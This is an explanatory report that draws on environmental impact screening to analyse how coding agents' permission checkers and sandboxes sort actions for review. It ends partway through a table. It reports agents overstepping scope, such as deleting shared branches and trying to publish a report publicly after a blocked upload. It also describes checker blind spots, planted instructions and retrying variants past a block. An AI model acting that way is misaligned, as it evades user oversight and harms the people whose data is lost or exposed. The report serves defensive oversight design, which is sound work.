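# Screening which AI agent actions need deeper review: lessons from environmental and other impact assessment

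## What is screening, and why does it matter for AI agents?

Environmental impact assessment is the study of how a proposed project, such as a dam or a quarry, would affect its surroundings, done before anyone decides whether to allow it. A thorough study is slow and expensive, and governments receive far more proposals than they could study thoroughly. They therefore start with screening, a quick decision on how much review each project gets.

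AI agents, which are AI models that run commands, edit files and send messages on a person's behalf, now pose a similar problem. Someone has to decide which of those actions can run immediately and which need a closer look. An environmental regulator may have weeks to make such a decision, but software often has only a second or two.

### Sorting before studying

The UN Environment Programme's *EIA Training Resource Manual* (2002), a course text on impact assessment, says screening is needed because too many projects could fall under assessment. Most have few or no impacts and drop out at this first stage. A smaller group needs some further work, and only a limited number, usually major projects, need the full study. The aim is to match the depth of review to the importance of what is at stake.

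That gives three tiers of review: none, light and full. In examples from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a community garden or a small building needs no assessment. Rural electrification or a small irrigation scheme normally gets a limited one, which concentrates on ways to reduce the damage. A large dam, a port or a mine gets the full study, because it may cause irreversible harm or force people from their homes. The World Bank calls these tiers categories C, B and A, in that order. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) describes the US versions: the categorical exclusion (over 95% of US reviews), the environmental assessment and the environmental impact statement. When the screener cannot tell which tier fits, the UN manual allows for a short further study solely to find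 out.

The proponent is the person, company or agency that wants to carry out the project. According to the manual, screening is usually the proponent's job, so the party with the most to gain from a light tier often picks the tier. In some countries, a public authority does the screening instead.

Screening is hard even for an honest screener, because the facts that would show whether a proposal needs a full study are largely the ones that the study would gather. Most proposals take an hour or less to screen, and screening should happen as early as possible, when the design is still unsettled and nobody has surveyed the site. IISD gives the example of a tourism project that seems low-risk at first. A closer look may reveal that it needs large amounts of drinking water, clears endangered plants, produces a lot of sewage and brings traffic to quiet roads.

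The manual's remedy is to keep the decision provisional. If new information turns up, the project should move to a higher or lower tier, and some procedures include a "bump-up" clause for this. Practice seems to be less flexible. In *The timing of EIA screening*, Baker and Robinson (2015), consultants who prepare screening requests in England, found that many local authorities no longer had in-house experts to judge a developer's claims, and that unsure authorities would ask for a full assessment to be safe. Developers often submitted the largest version of a scheme they might build, much larger than what they eventually proposed. A second screening, of the final design, might have given a different result, but second screenings were uncommon.

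### Two errors, and what rare harm does to them

A screen can make two kinds of error. A miss lets a harmful case through with too little review, and a false alarm sends an acceptable case to deeper review. A false alarm may still be a sensible decision when information is thin, even if the resulting study finds nothing. But it costs the proponent money, causes delay, and takes up a reviewer's time.

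False alarms are also easier to discover than misses, because a false alarm leads to a study that shows the worry was unfounded. Since a miss gets no study, the mistake surfaces only if someone later notices the damage and traces it back. Any regulator will therefore tend to know more about its false alarms than about its misses.

Rates make the two errors comparable across screens. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that the screen lets through. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable cases that it stops or sends to deeper review. Software engineers usually call these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. Here is an invented screen, with 1,000 cases of which 10 are harmful:

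| | Sent to deeper review | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The screen misses 2 of the 10 harmful cases, a miss rate of 20%, and flags 99 of the 990 acceptable cases, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Although it correctly passes 90% of acceptable cases, only 8 of the 107 cases it sends for deeper review are harmful, or about 7.5%.

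The reason is the make-up of the pool. Acceptable cases outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so a small slice of the acceptable cases is still much bigger than a large slice of the harmful ones. In general, if *p* is the share of cases that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

If the screen caught all 10 harmful cases, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 7.5% to 9.2%. If it still missed 2 but its false-alarm rate fell from 10% to 1%, it would raise about 10 false alarms alongside the 8 real ones, and the share would rise to 44%. If harm were a hundred times rarer, at 10 cases in 100,000, the original screen would raise 8 real alarms and 9,999 false ones.

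Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a screen when harmful cases are rare. The screen in the invented example gets 899 of 1,000 cases right. A screen that passed every case would get 990 right but miss all 10 harmful ones.

Doctors face the same calculation and often get it wrong. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes how Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians how likely colon cancer was after a positive stool test. The physicians knew that 0.3% of patients had the disease, that the test caught half of those cases, and that it gave a false alarm for 3% of healthy people. Their answers ranged from 1% to 99%, but the correct answer is about 5%. When another 24 physicians received the same facts as counts of people rather than percentages, 16 answered correctly. The figures for mammograms are closer to those in the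 invented table. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* puts the chance that a positive mammogram means cancer at about 9%, given cancer in 10 of every 1,000 women, a 90% detection rate and a 9% false-alarm rate.

Computer security faced this problem long before AI agents did. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is what limits a system for detecting break-ins, because break-ins are so rare among the events it monitors. Later measurements support this. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues at a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of them, or roughly two to thirteen a day, corresponded to true attacks. Another 27% were failed attack attempts. The largest group, 49%, were alerts where the detector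 correctly recognised the activity it was looking for, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. A better pattern-matcher would not remove these alerts, because ruling them out requires knowing why the activity took place.

### Agents, actions and old branches

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and its coding agent, Claude Code, is an ordinary example.

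Programmers usually work on code in branches, which are separate lines of development that they can later merge or discard. Some branches exist only on one programmer's machine, others are on a server the whole team uses, and old ones accumulate in both places. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a search pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete whatever matched.

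An action is a single tool call, such as the listing or the deletion, and the run is the whole sequence of actions the agent takes on the task. The listing changes nothing, so it needs no review. The deletion is destructive, and Anthropic treats it as irreversible. The main question is whether the shared branches are within the scope, which is the set of things the user has authorised the agent to change. The four-word request leaves this unclear, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

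Approval prompts and sandboxes are two ordinary safeguards for such a case. An approval prompt pauses the agent and asks the user to allow or refuse the next action. The decision then goes to the one person who knows what "old branches" meant, provided that approval fatigue has not stopped them from reading the prompts. A sandbox is a technical enclosure that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. According to OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, the sandbox sets the boundary and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. A sandbox with no network access would have kept the agent away from the shared server, but it would not have protected a branch on the user's own machine that the user wanted to keep.

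The tiers apply fairly easily to AI agents. Some actions can run without review, some can get a quick automated check, and a few can wait for a person to review them properly. OpenAI runs Codex internally in much this way, letting everyday low-risk actions go ahead and stopping higher-risk ones for review. The agent is the equivalent of the proponent because it proposes the action.

Reviewers of agent actions also have to screen with little information, though the problem takes a different form. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes the automated reviewer that Gomes and McPeak built for the code editor Cursor. They note that the same command can be harmless in one workflow and unacceptable in another. An instruction to run a script called script.py, for example, reveals almost nothing until the reviewer knows what the file contains. Their reviewer can open and read the file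 before deciding, which is faster than any environmental screener can inspect a site. But the file doesn't show what the user wanted, which was the missing fact in the case of the branches.

AI agents also take a large number of actions. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each user message set off around 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100. A typical session had about four such exchanges, or roughly 40 actions. At an hour each, the upper end of the UN manual's estimate for most proposals, screening one session would take a reviewer a full working week. Agents also increasingly use tools that change something outside the model, rather than only read or analyse. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools by what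 they let an agent do. It found that tools that make such changes rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, with downloads as a proxy for use.

The best available figures on how much agent activity could do lasting damage come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. It examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other organisations' software uses to access Claude. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

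Both numbers need caution because Claude itself made the ratings and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. When they checked the method, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. Claude rated each call separately, though it could see the conversation leading up to it. The researchers had no reliable way to join calls into runs, so the results would not show harm that builds up over many small steps. Some of the riskiest-looking calls were probably safety tests rather than real work.

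An irreversible action also isn't necessarily harmful. A routine order confirmation can't be unsent, but it does no harm, while restoring a file that an agent wrongly overwrote may be possible in principle and still take someone a day. So 0.8% can't simply go into the formula as the share of harmful cases, but it does give a sense of scale. It amounts to about 8,000 calls in that sample. If all of them deserved a closer look, a screen that caught every one and had a 10% false-alarm rate would also stop about 99,000 other calls.

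The human share may not stay the same either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that, by default, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would no longer ask the user to approve each action. Instead, a separate model called a permission checker would allow or block what the agent proposes. Claude Code is a different product from the API, whose traffic the February sample covered, but the change moves a great deal of screening from people to software.

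Environmental regulators have been screening projects for much longer. President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act, the law behind the American tiers, on 1 January 1970. Since then, agencies have had to deal with projects placed in the wrong tier, developers who split a scheme to keep each part small, and more paperwork than their staff could read. What can fifty years of project screening teach about sorting agent actions?

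## How do regulators sort projects into no, light and full assessment?

American agencies sort projects mainly by kind. They keep lists of actions that rarely do serious damage, and let those through unless a check of the individual case finds something unusual. European countries rely more on size and look more closely at mid-sized projects.

### The American sequence

Suppose a company wants to run half a mile of power line across federal land to connect a small solar farm. It needs a permit from the agency that manages the land, and the agency must first work out how much review the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires.

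The agency first asks whether the permit is a *major federal action*, meaning one under substantial federal control and responsibility. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section excludes private projects with little or no federal funding or involvement. NEPA review also doesn't normally apply where the agency has no discretion or where Congress has exempted the activity, as the Congressional Research Service notes it has for some microchip factories. This question removes many projects. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), an analysis for the non-profit Clean Air Task Force, estimates that about 95% of US solar capacity is on private land, where most projects never need a NEPA decision. The invented power line needs one because it crosses federal land.

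Next the agency looks for a categorical exclusion that fits, perhaps one for power lines under a mile long on land that earlier work has disturbed. It then checks for extraordinary circumstances, such as an endangered plant on the route. If it finds none, the review is over, usually within days or weeks. Some agencies then need only an internal sign-off, while others write down their reasons.

If no exclusion fits and the agency can already foresee a significant effect, it must prepare a full environmental impact statement, which also examines alternatives to the project. If no exclusion fits but the agency expects no significant effect, or doesn't know, it prepares an environmental assessment, a concise public document. The assessment leads either to a *finding of no significant impact*, which closes the review, or to a full statement.

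Under the provision that FindLaw reproduces as *Procedure for determination of level of review*, the agency may use any reliable data to make these choices. It has to commission new research only if the research is essential for choosing between alternatives and the cost and delay are reasonable.

Until recently, the details of this sequence came from regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality, a small White House office, first issued in 1978. In 2023 Congress added the categorical exclusion to the Act itself, let agencies adopt one another's exclusions, and set time and page limits for the longer documents. In February 2025 a federal court in North Dakota held that the Council had no power to issue binding regulations, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program recounts. The Council withdrew all its regulations, effective 11 April 2025. A final rule followed on 8 January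 2026, according to the Council's *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act Guidance* (2026), a notice in the government's official journal.

That leaves the statute, each agency's own procedures, and advice. The current advice is the Council on Environmental Quality's *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (2026), a memorandum of 9 April with no legal force. By July 2025 several agencies had adopted new rules or guidance of their own, but others still used decades-old procedures that no longer matched the Act, so two agencies could treat the same power line differently.

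### How a category earns its exclusion

By law, a categorical exclusion covers a category of actions that an agency has determined "normally does not significantly affect the quality of the human environment". The Council on Environmental Quality reads "normally" as "considerably more often than not" but gives no percentage.

An agency that wants a new exclusion compiles a *substantiation record*, a written file of the evidence behind its determination. A few paragraphs may be enough for actions with negligible effects. The Council reviews the draft, typically for 30 days. The agency then publishes a notice of where to find the record, but doesn't have to invite comments. The Council's former regulations were stricter, requiring both public comment and evidence that the category had no significant effect "individually or in the aggregate".

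Agencies often use past environmental assessments as evidence for an exclusion. If an agency has assessed short power lines many times and kept finding no significant impact, it can argue that the next one doesn't need an assessment. If the assessments that did find significant impacts all concerned long lines, the agency can limit the exclusion by length. If the impacts were insignificant only because of a precaution, such as building only at a certain time of year, the exclusion should require it too. Typical limits are "less than one mile in length" or "in previously disturbed areas". An agency can also rely on expert judgement, published research, or another agency's exclusion for similar actions. The Council's online index lists over 2,000 exclusions from more than 80 agencies.

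This is a sensible way to learn from experience, but past assessments are weaker evidence than they look, because a finding of no significant impact is a forecast made before construction. The Council encourages agencies to use any data they have on what happened afterwards, but explicitly does not require them to collect it. An agency can therefore exclude a category on the basis of many predictions that nobody checked.

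The number of past assessments also matters. If an agency has assessed a fair sample of 60 actions in a category and found no significant effects, the true share of harmful actions could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The guidance sets no minimum number. Software companies could collect enough cases more easily, since agents take so many actions, but they too would have to find out what happened after each one.

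Congress can write an exclusion into law even if the actions it covers are not normally harmless. According to the Congressional Research Service, such an exclusion may stay in place even if the actions turn out to do significant damage. An agency that has adopted another agency's exclusion can also keep using it after the original agency withdraws it, as long as the reasoning behind it still holds.

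### Unusual cases in an ordinary category

A category can pass a test of what its actions normally do even if some of them are harmful. Suppose a hypothetical category covers 1,000 actions a year, of which 50 would do significant harm. It would easily count as normally harmless because the other 95% would not. If the agency excluded the whole category without checking individual actions, all 50 harmful ones would go ahead without study. Checking individual cases is therefore the main protection within an excluded category.

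The 2026 guidance leaves this check to the agency's judgement. Unless its own procedures rule this out, an agency can use the exclusion despite an extraordinary circumstance if it decides that a significant effect is unlikely, or if the proponent changes the project to avoid one. The agency should briefly record its reasons. In the power-line example, the company might move two poles away from the endangered plant, and the permit would stay in the lowest tier.

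This flexibility is reasonable because a rule that always required an assessment would produce many unnecessary ones. A rare plant at the far edge of a site, for example, may be in no danger. But the agency that judges the danger may want the project to go ahead, and it may explain its decision only in a short note.

The old-branches case has the same two layers. Deleting an old branch is routine for a programmer, and someone listing safe agent actions might well include it. The extraordinary circumstance would be that the branch was on a server the whole team used.

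### Which tiers agencies use

Zapatka and Landau published the largest recent count in September 2026. They used a public collection of NEPA documents, mostly from 2000 to 2025, that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had made machine-readable. Agencies had used a categorical exclusion for 91% of the 31,508 energy-related reviews in the collection. The share was 96% at the Department of Energy and 87% at the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the country's federal land. Solar projects with more generating capacity were more likely to get a deeper review.

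The 91% figure describes those two agencies better than it describes the government as a whole. They account for all but about 760 of the reviews, because the collection covers exclusions and assessments more or less completely only for them. For other agencies, it has most of the full impact statements since 2012 but few of the exclusions. This probably makes exclusions look rarer than they are. The government's own estimate is that exclusions make up over 95% of all NEPA reviews.

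A count of reviews also doesn't measure how much environmental damage goes unstudied. Many of the exclusions were for administrative tasks or research funding, and one large project can matter more than hundreds of those. The documents don't show whether an exclusion was the right choice. Zapatka and Landau warn that agencies undermine the process when they use exclusions mainly for speed, and they recommend that every agency publish its exclusion decisions so outsiders can examine them.

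### Annexes and traffic lights in Europe

The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment sorts projects into two lists. Projects in Annex I, such as motorways and oil refineries, always need a full assessment. Annex II lists types of project that may need one, such as wind farms and shopping centres. Each member state decides which of these need an assessment by setting thresholds, examining projects case by case, or both.

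Either way, states must consider the criteria in Annex III. These cover the project itself, including its size and how its effects add to those of other projects; its location, including how much the surroundings can absorb; and its likely impact, including how long the damage would last and whether it could be reversed. States also have an overriding duty to ensure that any project on these lists that is likely to have significant effects because of its nature, size or location is assessed before the authorities approve it.

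Many countries sort Annex II projects by "traffic light", a term that the European Commission's *On the Application and Effectiveness of the EIA Directive* used in 2003. Red projects always get a full assessment, amber projects are examined individually, and green projects never need a full assessment. In Germany, for example, a shopping centre with 5,000 square metres of floor space or more is red, one from 1,200 up to 5,000 is amber, and anything smaller is green.

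Countries set very different thresholds for assessment. The Commission found that a project that automatically got a full assessment in one member state might get only an individual examination in another. It did not look into why the thresholds differed.

The Annex III criteria leave a lot to judgement, and officials don't always use all of them. *Udbyttet af VVM* (Christensen, Elsborg and colleagues, 2003), an evaluation for the Danish environment ministry, found that eight of the 12 authorities responsible for screening in Denmark used checklists. Only three of those checklists followed the official criteria. The other five dealt almost entirely with location, and none of the authorities had a working criterion for cumulative effects. *EIA-screening reform for Europe?* discusses tying screening to specific environmental rules, such as the EU's habitat protection requirements, as one remedy,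 so that less depends on words like "important".

### What each design gains and loses

A fixed threshold is predictable and easy to apply. A German developer who plans 1,100 square metres of shops knows without asking anyone which level of assessment applies. But floor space doesn't measure how sensitive the site is, and a small building next to a rare wetland may do more harm than a large one on an old car park. Fieldfisher Ireland's *Report on Thresholds and Criteria in Respect of Projects* (2025), which the law firm wrote for Ireland's planning regulator, identifies this as the main risk of a hard green band, because a harmful project below the line can win approval without any consideration under the directive.

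Some countries lower the threshold in sensitive places. In Austria, a wind farm normally needs an assessment from 30 megawatts, or from 15 if it stands above 1,000 metres. In specially protected areas, a wind farm of 15 megawatts or more gets an individual examination to decide whether it needs an assessment. Lower thresholds keep the rule fairly predictable, but they help only where someone has already mapped the sensitive place. England and France also let the authorities call in a project that falls below the threshold, while Germany and Austria do not. Fieldfisher Ireland considers this power prudent for any system with a green band.

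Ireland reviews every project on its list. Projects above the threshold get a full assessment. For those below it, the planning authority makes at least a brief preliminary examination of whether there is any real likelihood of significant effects. If there is serious doubt, the developer has to supply more information, and the authority considers the same question in more depth. Most projects therefore take little effort to check.

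The Netherlands examines most Annex II projects individually, with few thresholds. Anyone who builds or extends a theme park there needs an examination, whatever its size. Fieldfisher Ireland took the following figures from a European Commission study, which warned that the national data were incomplete:

| | Projects examined | Sent to full assessment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2018 | 906 | 3 | 0.3% |
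| Netherlands, 2021 | 896 | 15 | 1.7% |
| Austria, 2018 | 79 | 6 | 7.6% |
| Austria, 2021 | 78 | 2 | 2.6% |

Austria's thresholds remove many small projects before any examination, which may be why it examined fewer projects and sent a larger share of them to full assessment. The numbers are too small to conclude much more than that. The Netherlands considers the location of nearly every project, but its hundreds of examinations lead to only a handful of full assessments.

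Screening takes work, and waiting for the decision can also delay construction. Denmark changed its screening rules for buried power cables and substations on 1 January 2026. Its grid operator, Energinet, expects the change to save six to twelve months on several projects, according to doi.dk's *New rules give Energinet greater flexibility in environmental screening* (2026).

Examining projects individually is also less predictable than applying a threshold. The highest Dutch administrative court accepts that authorities may decide comparable cases differently. It also expects an authority that demands a full assessment to rely on generally accepted science. In 2023 the court let a municipality approve a farm with several hundred goats without a full assessment, because there was no accepted science on the health risks to neighbours.

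The American lists work best for clearing small, repetitive actions that are too numerous to examine individually. Agencies can account for location by limiting an exclusion or through extraordinary circumstances. But the lists depend heavily on the agency's choice of category and on a quick check that may leave little record. The Irish arrangement takes more work per project, but it doesn't require regulators to assume in advance that a whole class is safe.

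### Projects that change in order to pass

Screening can improve projects even when few go on to full assessment, because proponents may change their plans to avoid the assessment. Nielsen, Christensen and Kørnøv (2005), in *EIA screening in Denmark*, concluded that screening is in effect a form of regulation in its own right, and that it can be cost-effective and benefit the environment.

The most detailed figures come from the 2003 evaluation by the same three researchers and colleagues. Christensen and colleagues telephoned applicants and their consultants about 98 screening cases, 55 of them livestock farms. The project had changed in 44 cases (45%). The share was 53% for livestock farms and 35% for other projects. Changes were about as common before the application as after it, and some projects changed at both stages. Farmers reduced the planned herd, moved a building or chose different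 fields for spreading manure. Other applicants changed the size or site of a project, or added noise control. The benefit applicants mentioned most often was avoiding a full assessment.

Most of the changes were small. The researchers thought their count was a minimum, because applicants forget some adjustments and don't regard others as changes. But some of the improvements might have happened without screening, and there was no comparison group to show how many. Of the 13 projects that went to full assessment, nine did so despite being changed, probably because the applicants with the most to worry about were the most likely to make changes.

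Officials often encouraged the changes. About two-thirds of those interviewed said they deliberately used screening to prevent damage or adjust projects so that a full assessment became unnecessary. One county had begun asking farmers for crop-rotation plans that would reduce nitrogen pollution, and when interviewed, it had sent no cases to full assessment in 2002. An official in another county thought screening did more for the environment overall than full assessment did, simply because so many projects were screened. Denmark was screening 2,000 to 2,500 a year.

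Informal adjustment of projects seems to have continued. *The ‘grey’ assessment practice of IA screening* describes a later survey of 121 Danish practitioners, who reported that it was common before or during screening. The motives were partly to save the cost of a full assessment and partly environmental. Screening might lead AI agents to adjust their proposals in a similar way. For example, an agent that expected a reviewer to stop it from deleting shared branches could propose deleting only branches on the user's own machine.

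A full assessment lets the authorities attach binding conditions to a project, but a Danish screening decision did not give them the same power over these informal improvements. If a farmer promised a different crop rotation to pass screening, someone had to check later that it had happened. Kørnøv and Christensen (2009), in *Changes in Livestock Projects on the Basis of Environmental Impact Assessment Screening*, concluded that farms needed more systematic inspection to make sure the changes lasted.

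Applicants also change projects in ways that benefit only themselves. Danish pig farms above 250 animal units, a measure of herd size, automatically needed a full assessment, and many applications to expand were for 249. One farmer applied for 247 units, but the county demanded a full assessment anyway because of the farm's location. The farmer then raised the application to 450 units to get their money's worth from the assessment.

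## How do today's coding agents decide which actions to check?

Several leading coding agents have recently started to run routine actions immediately and pass the rest to a permission checker. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026 for *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Of these, 16 limited what the agent could reach, 15 asked users to approve individual actions, and 14 let users write policies for the agent to follow. Wang and colleagues concluded that no deployed product relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. By August, Claude Code, one of the products they discussed, was leaving most of those judgements to a model by default.

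### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic calls its version auto mode. It launched the feature as a research preview for customers on the Team plan (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026), dated 28 September, reports that version 2.1.283 had made it the general default by then. According to Anthropic's documentation, the new default covers every plan for people who work in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the next week, on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

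Some sessions still start in manual mode, where the user approves most actions. These include sessions at organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, and unattended runs started by a script. Nobody can answer a prompt during an unattended run, so Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the script's author has arranged for it in advance.

In auto mode, Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order of steps and stops at the first one that applies. It starts with rules that the user or their organisation has written. A deny rule blocks a matching action, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule lets the action run. The permission checker can't overrule a deny or ask rule.

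If no rule matches, Claude Code lets the agent read files, search code and edit files inside the project folder without a check. Anthropic leaves these edits unchecked because version control keeps earlier copies, so programmers can review the changes afterwards. Almost everything else goes to the checker, mostly shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the folder.

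A few locations get extra protection. For example, Claude Code sends changes to its own configuration files to the checker, even if the files are inside the project folder or the changes match an allow rule. The first time the agent tries to read something outside the project folder, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow such reads.

Users' own allow rules can be very broad. A rule that allows any command beginning with "python" allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet. Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. The figures were 5% for rules allowing any shell command and another 43% for rules allowing a whole programming language. Auto mode suspends rules this broad because the checker would otherwise never receive the most dangerous commands.

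Narrow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, still apply, but they can let a harmful command through if the agent adds an option the rule's author didn't think of. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes a setting that closes this gap by sending every shell command to the checker, which adds a short wait each time.

### A fast filter, then a slower check

In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, the permission checker works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a one-word answer, yes to block the action or no to allow it. It is instructed to err towards blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs.

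If the filter flags the action, the same model reads the same material again, but this time it must reason through the case before answering. Its second answer replaces the first. Only the final instruction differs between the two stages, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

Harmful actions are rare, so a filter that errs towards blocking will mostly raise false alarms. The slower stage removes most of these but also lets through some harmful actions that the filter caught. Anthropic could have run the slower stage on every action, but that would have made each one slower and more expensive, and most actions pass the filter.

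The checker receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions for Claude, and the agent's actions other than simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. The agent does read that material, so a separate scanner checks it first and adds a warning if it finds any such instructions.

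With so much material left out, the checker sometimes lacks a fact it needs. For example, the agent might try to delete a folder using a command that contains a placeholder for the folder's name, when the name itself appeared only in the output of an earlier command. The checker can't determine what would be deleted, so it blocks the command. The agent can try again with the full name written out.

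Anthropic has filled some of these gaps one at a time. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now looks for any such work and passes the result to the checker. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the checker is instructed to judge what the script does, even if the command that starts it looks harmless.

Since March, Anthropic's servers have begun reviewing actions in many sessions as part of the request that runs the agent, so Claude Code doesn't have to send a separate one. In most sessions, the checker also now scores each action on an internal severity scale instead of writing an explanation.

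### Block rules, exceptions and consent

The checker started with more than twenty block rules, which Anthropic sorted into four groups. They cover destroying or leaking data; weakening security, for example by turning off logging; trusting unfamiliar code or destinations; and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed more than 40 kinds of blocked action, including releasing software to customers, irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, and disabling a test that guards a security feature.

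Some harmless actions match a block rule, so there is also a list of exceptions. For instance, the agent may install software packages that the project already lists as requirements.

No exception or user request can override a *hard denial*. The built-in hard denial blocks sending private code or secrets outside the trusted environment, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The other block rules can be overridden by an exception or an explicit request from the user.

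A request counts as explicit only if it is specific. According to Anthropic, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared copy of a branch, but "clean up the repo" does not. The rule on deleting branches from a shared server requires the user to name both the deletion and its target. "Clean up old branches" names neither, so the checker should block the deletion in the earlier example. Approval normally covers only one action, so the next deletion needs its own approval.

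Users can also narrow the scope in conversation. If someone tells Claude "don't push", the checker treats that as a reason to block any attempt to send code to the server until the user withdraws the instruction. But the checker finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, so the limit is lost if Claude Code removes that message when shortening a long conversation to save space. A written deny rule still applies after the conversation is shortened.

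Companies need deny rules for a similar reason. A company can add soft block rules to the checker for all its developers, but any developer can write an exception that overrides them. Developers can't override a deny rule in the company's central settings.

### Codex and the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox to decide which actions to check. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in a chosen folder, and run commands that stay within these limits, but it has no network access. Bolin (2026) explains in *Inside the Codex sandbox* that the sandbox works on macOS, Linux and Windows, and that users control its limits.

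An agent must request permission to act outside the sandbox. Until April 2026, the request went to the user, who could avoid being asked only by switching to a mode with no enforced limits. OpenAI then added Auto-review, which sends the request to a separate agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that the agent doing the task should not also review the requests, because it is under pressure to finish and may treat the sandbox boundary as another obstacle.

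OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* describes the feature as changing who reviews the agent's requests, without giving the agent new permissions. The reviewer receives requests to run a command with fewer restrictions, reach the network, edit files elsewhere on the computer, or open a new website. It weighs what the user asked for against the harm the action could do, and may approve a risky action that the user clearly requested.

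The Codex reviewer gets more material than Anthropic's checker. It receives the agent's visible messages and the results of earlier actions, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, but rarely does.

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
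| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| – approved | 713 |
| – denied, and the agent continued by a safer path | 4 |
| – denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests, whereas Auto-review did so for only three, a 240-fold reduction. OpenAI's general figure is roughly 200-fold. The proportions vary with the work and with how the user has set up the sandbox.

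The snapshot doesn't show whether the seven denials were correct, or whether any of the 713 approvals were mistakes. It does show how much depends on where the sandbox boundary lies, since the sandbox settled about 93% of the actions without review. A harmful action that stays inside the boundary never reaches the reviewer. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises users to make narrow changes to the boundary, such as adding one folder, and warns that a broad rule like "python" can undo the boundary altogether.

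### Cursor, Qwen Code and others

Cursor has made its own Auto-review the default for new users. Auto-review handles many commands with a sandbox or with allowlists, which are lists of actions that can run without review, and sends the rest to a reviewer model. Gomes and McPeak chose a small model because the reviewer had to be fast, but found that models that reasoned less weren't always faster. A model that struggled to understand a case could take longer and still reach a worse answer.

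They also ran the same test cases repeatedly. If the checker allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they took this as a sign that its instructions were unclear and rewrote them.

Qwen Code, a coding agent built around Alibaba's Qwen models, has a design very close to Anthropic's. Qwen Code's *Auto Mode* describes unchecked edits inside the project folder, a list of safe tools, and a checker with a fast stage and a slow stage. The fast stage adds about 0.3 seconds to a shell command. If the slow stage also runs, the total wait is three to five seconds.

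To keep passwords and private files away from its checker, Qwen Code gives it only the name of a tool from another company, not what the agent would use the tool to do, unless the tool's maker has arranged otherwise. The checker therefore blocks most of these actions. A user who trusts the tool has to write an allow rule, after which the checker no longer reviews it at all, so the precaution can lead to less review. LangChain's Deep Agents Code also allows routine actions and has a model review the rest.

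### What happens after a denial

The run rarely ends when the checker blocks an action. The agent receives a message, usually with the reason for the block, and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task without working around the block. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

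In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative more than half of the times it was denied an action. Cursor blocked about 4% of reviewed actions, but users were interrupted in only about 7% of conversations. An agent can revise a proposal in seconds, much more easily than the Danish farmers could.

The ease of trying again is also a risk, because an agent might keep proposing variants until one gets through. All of these products therefore limit repeated denials:

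| | Limit | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
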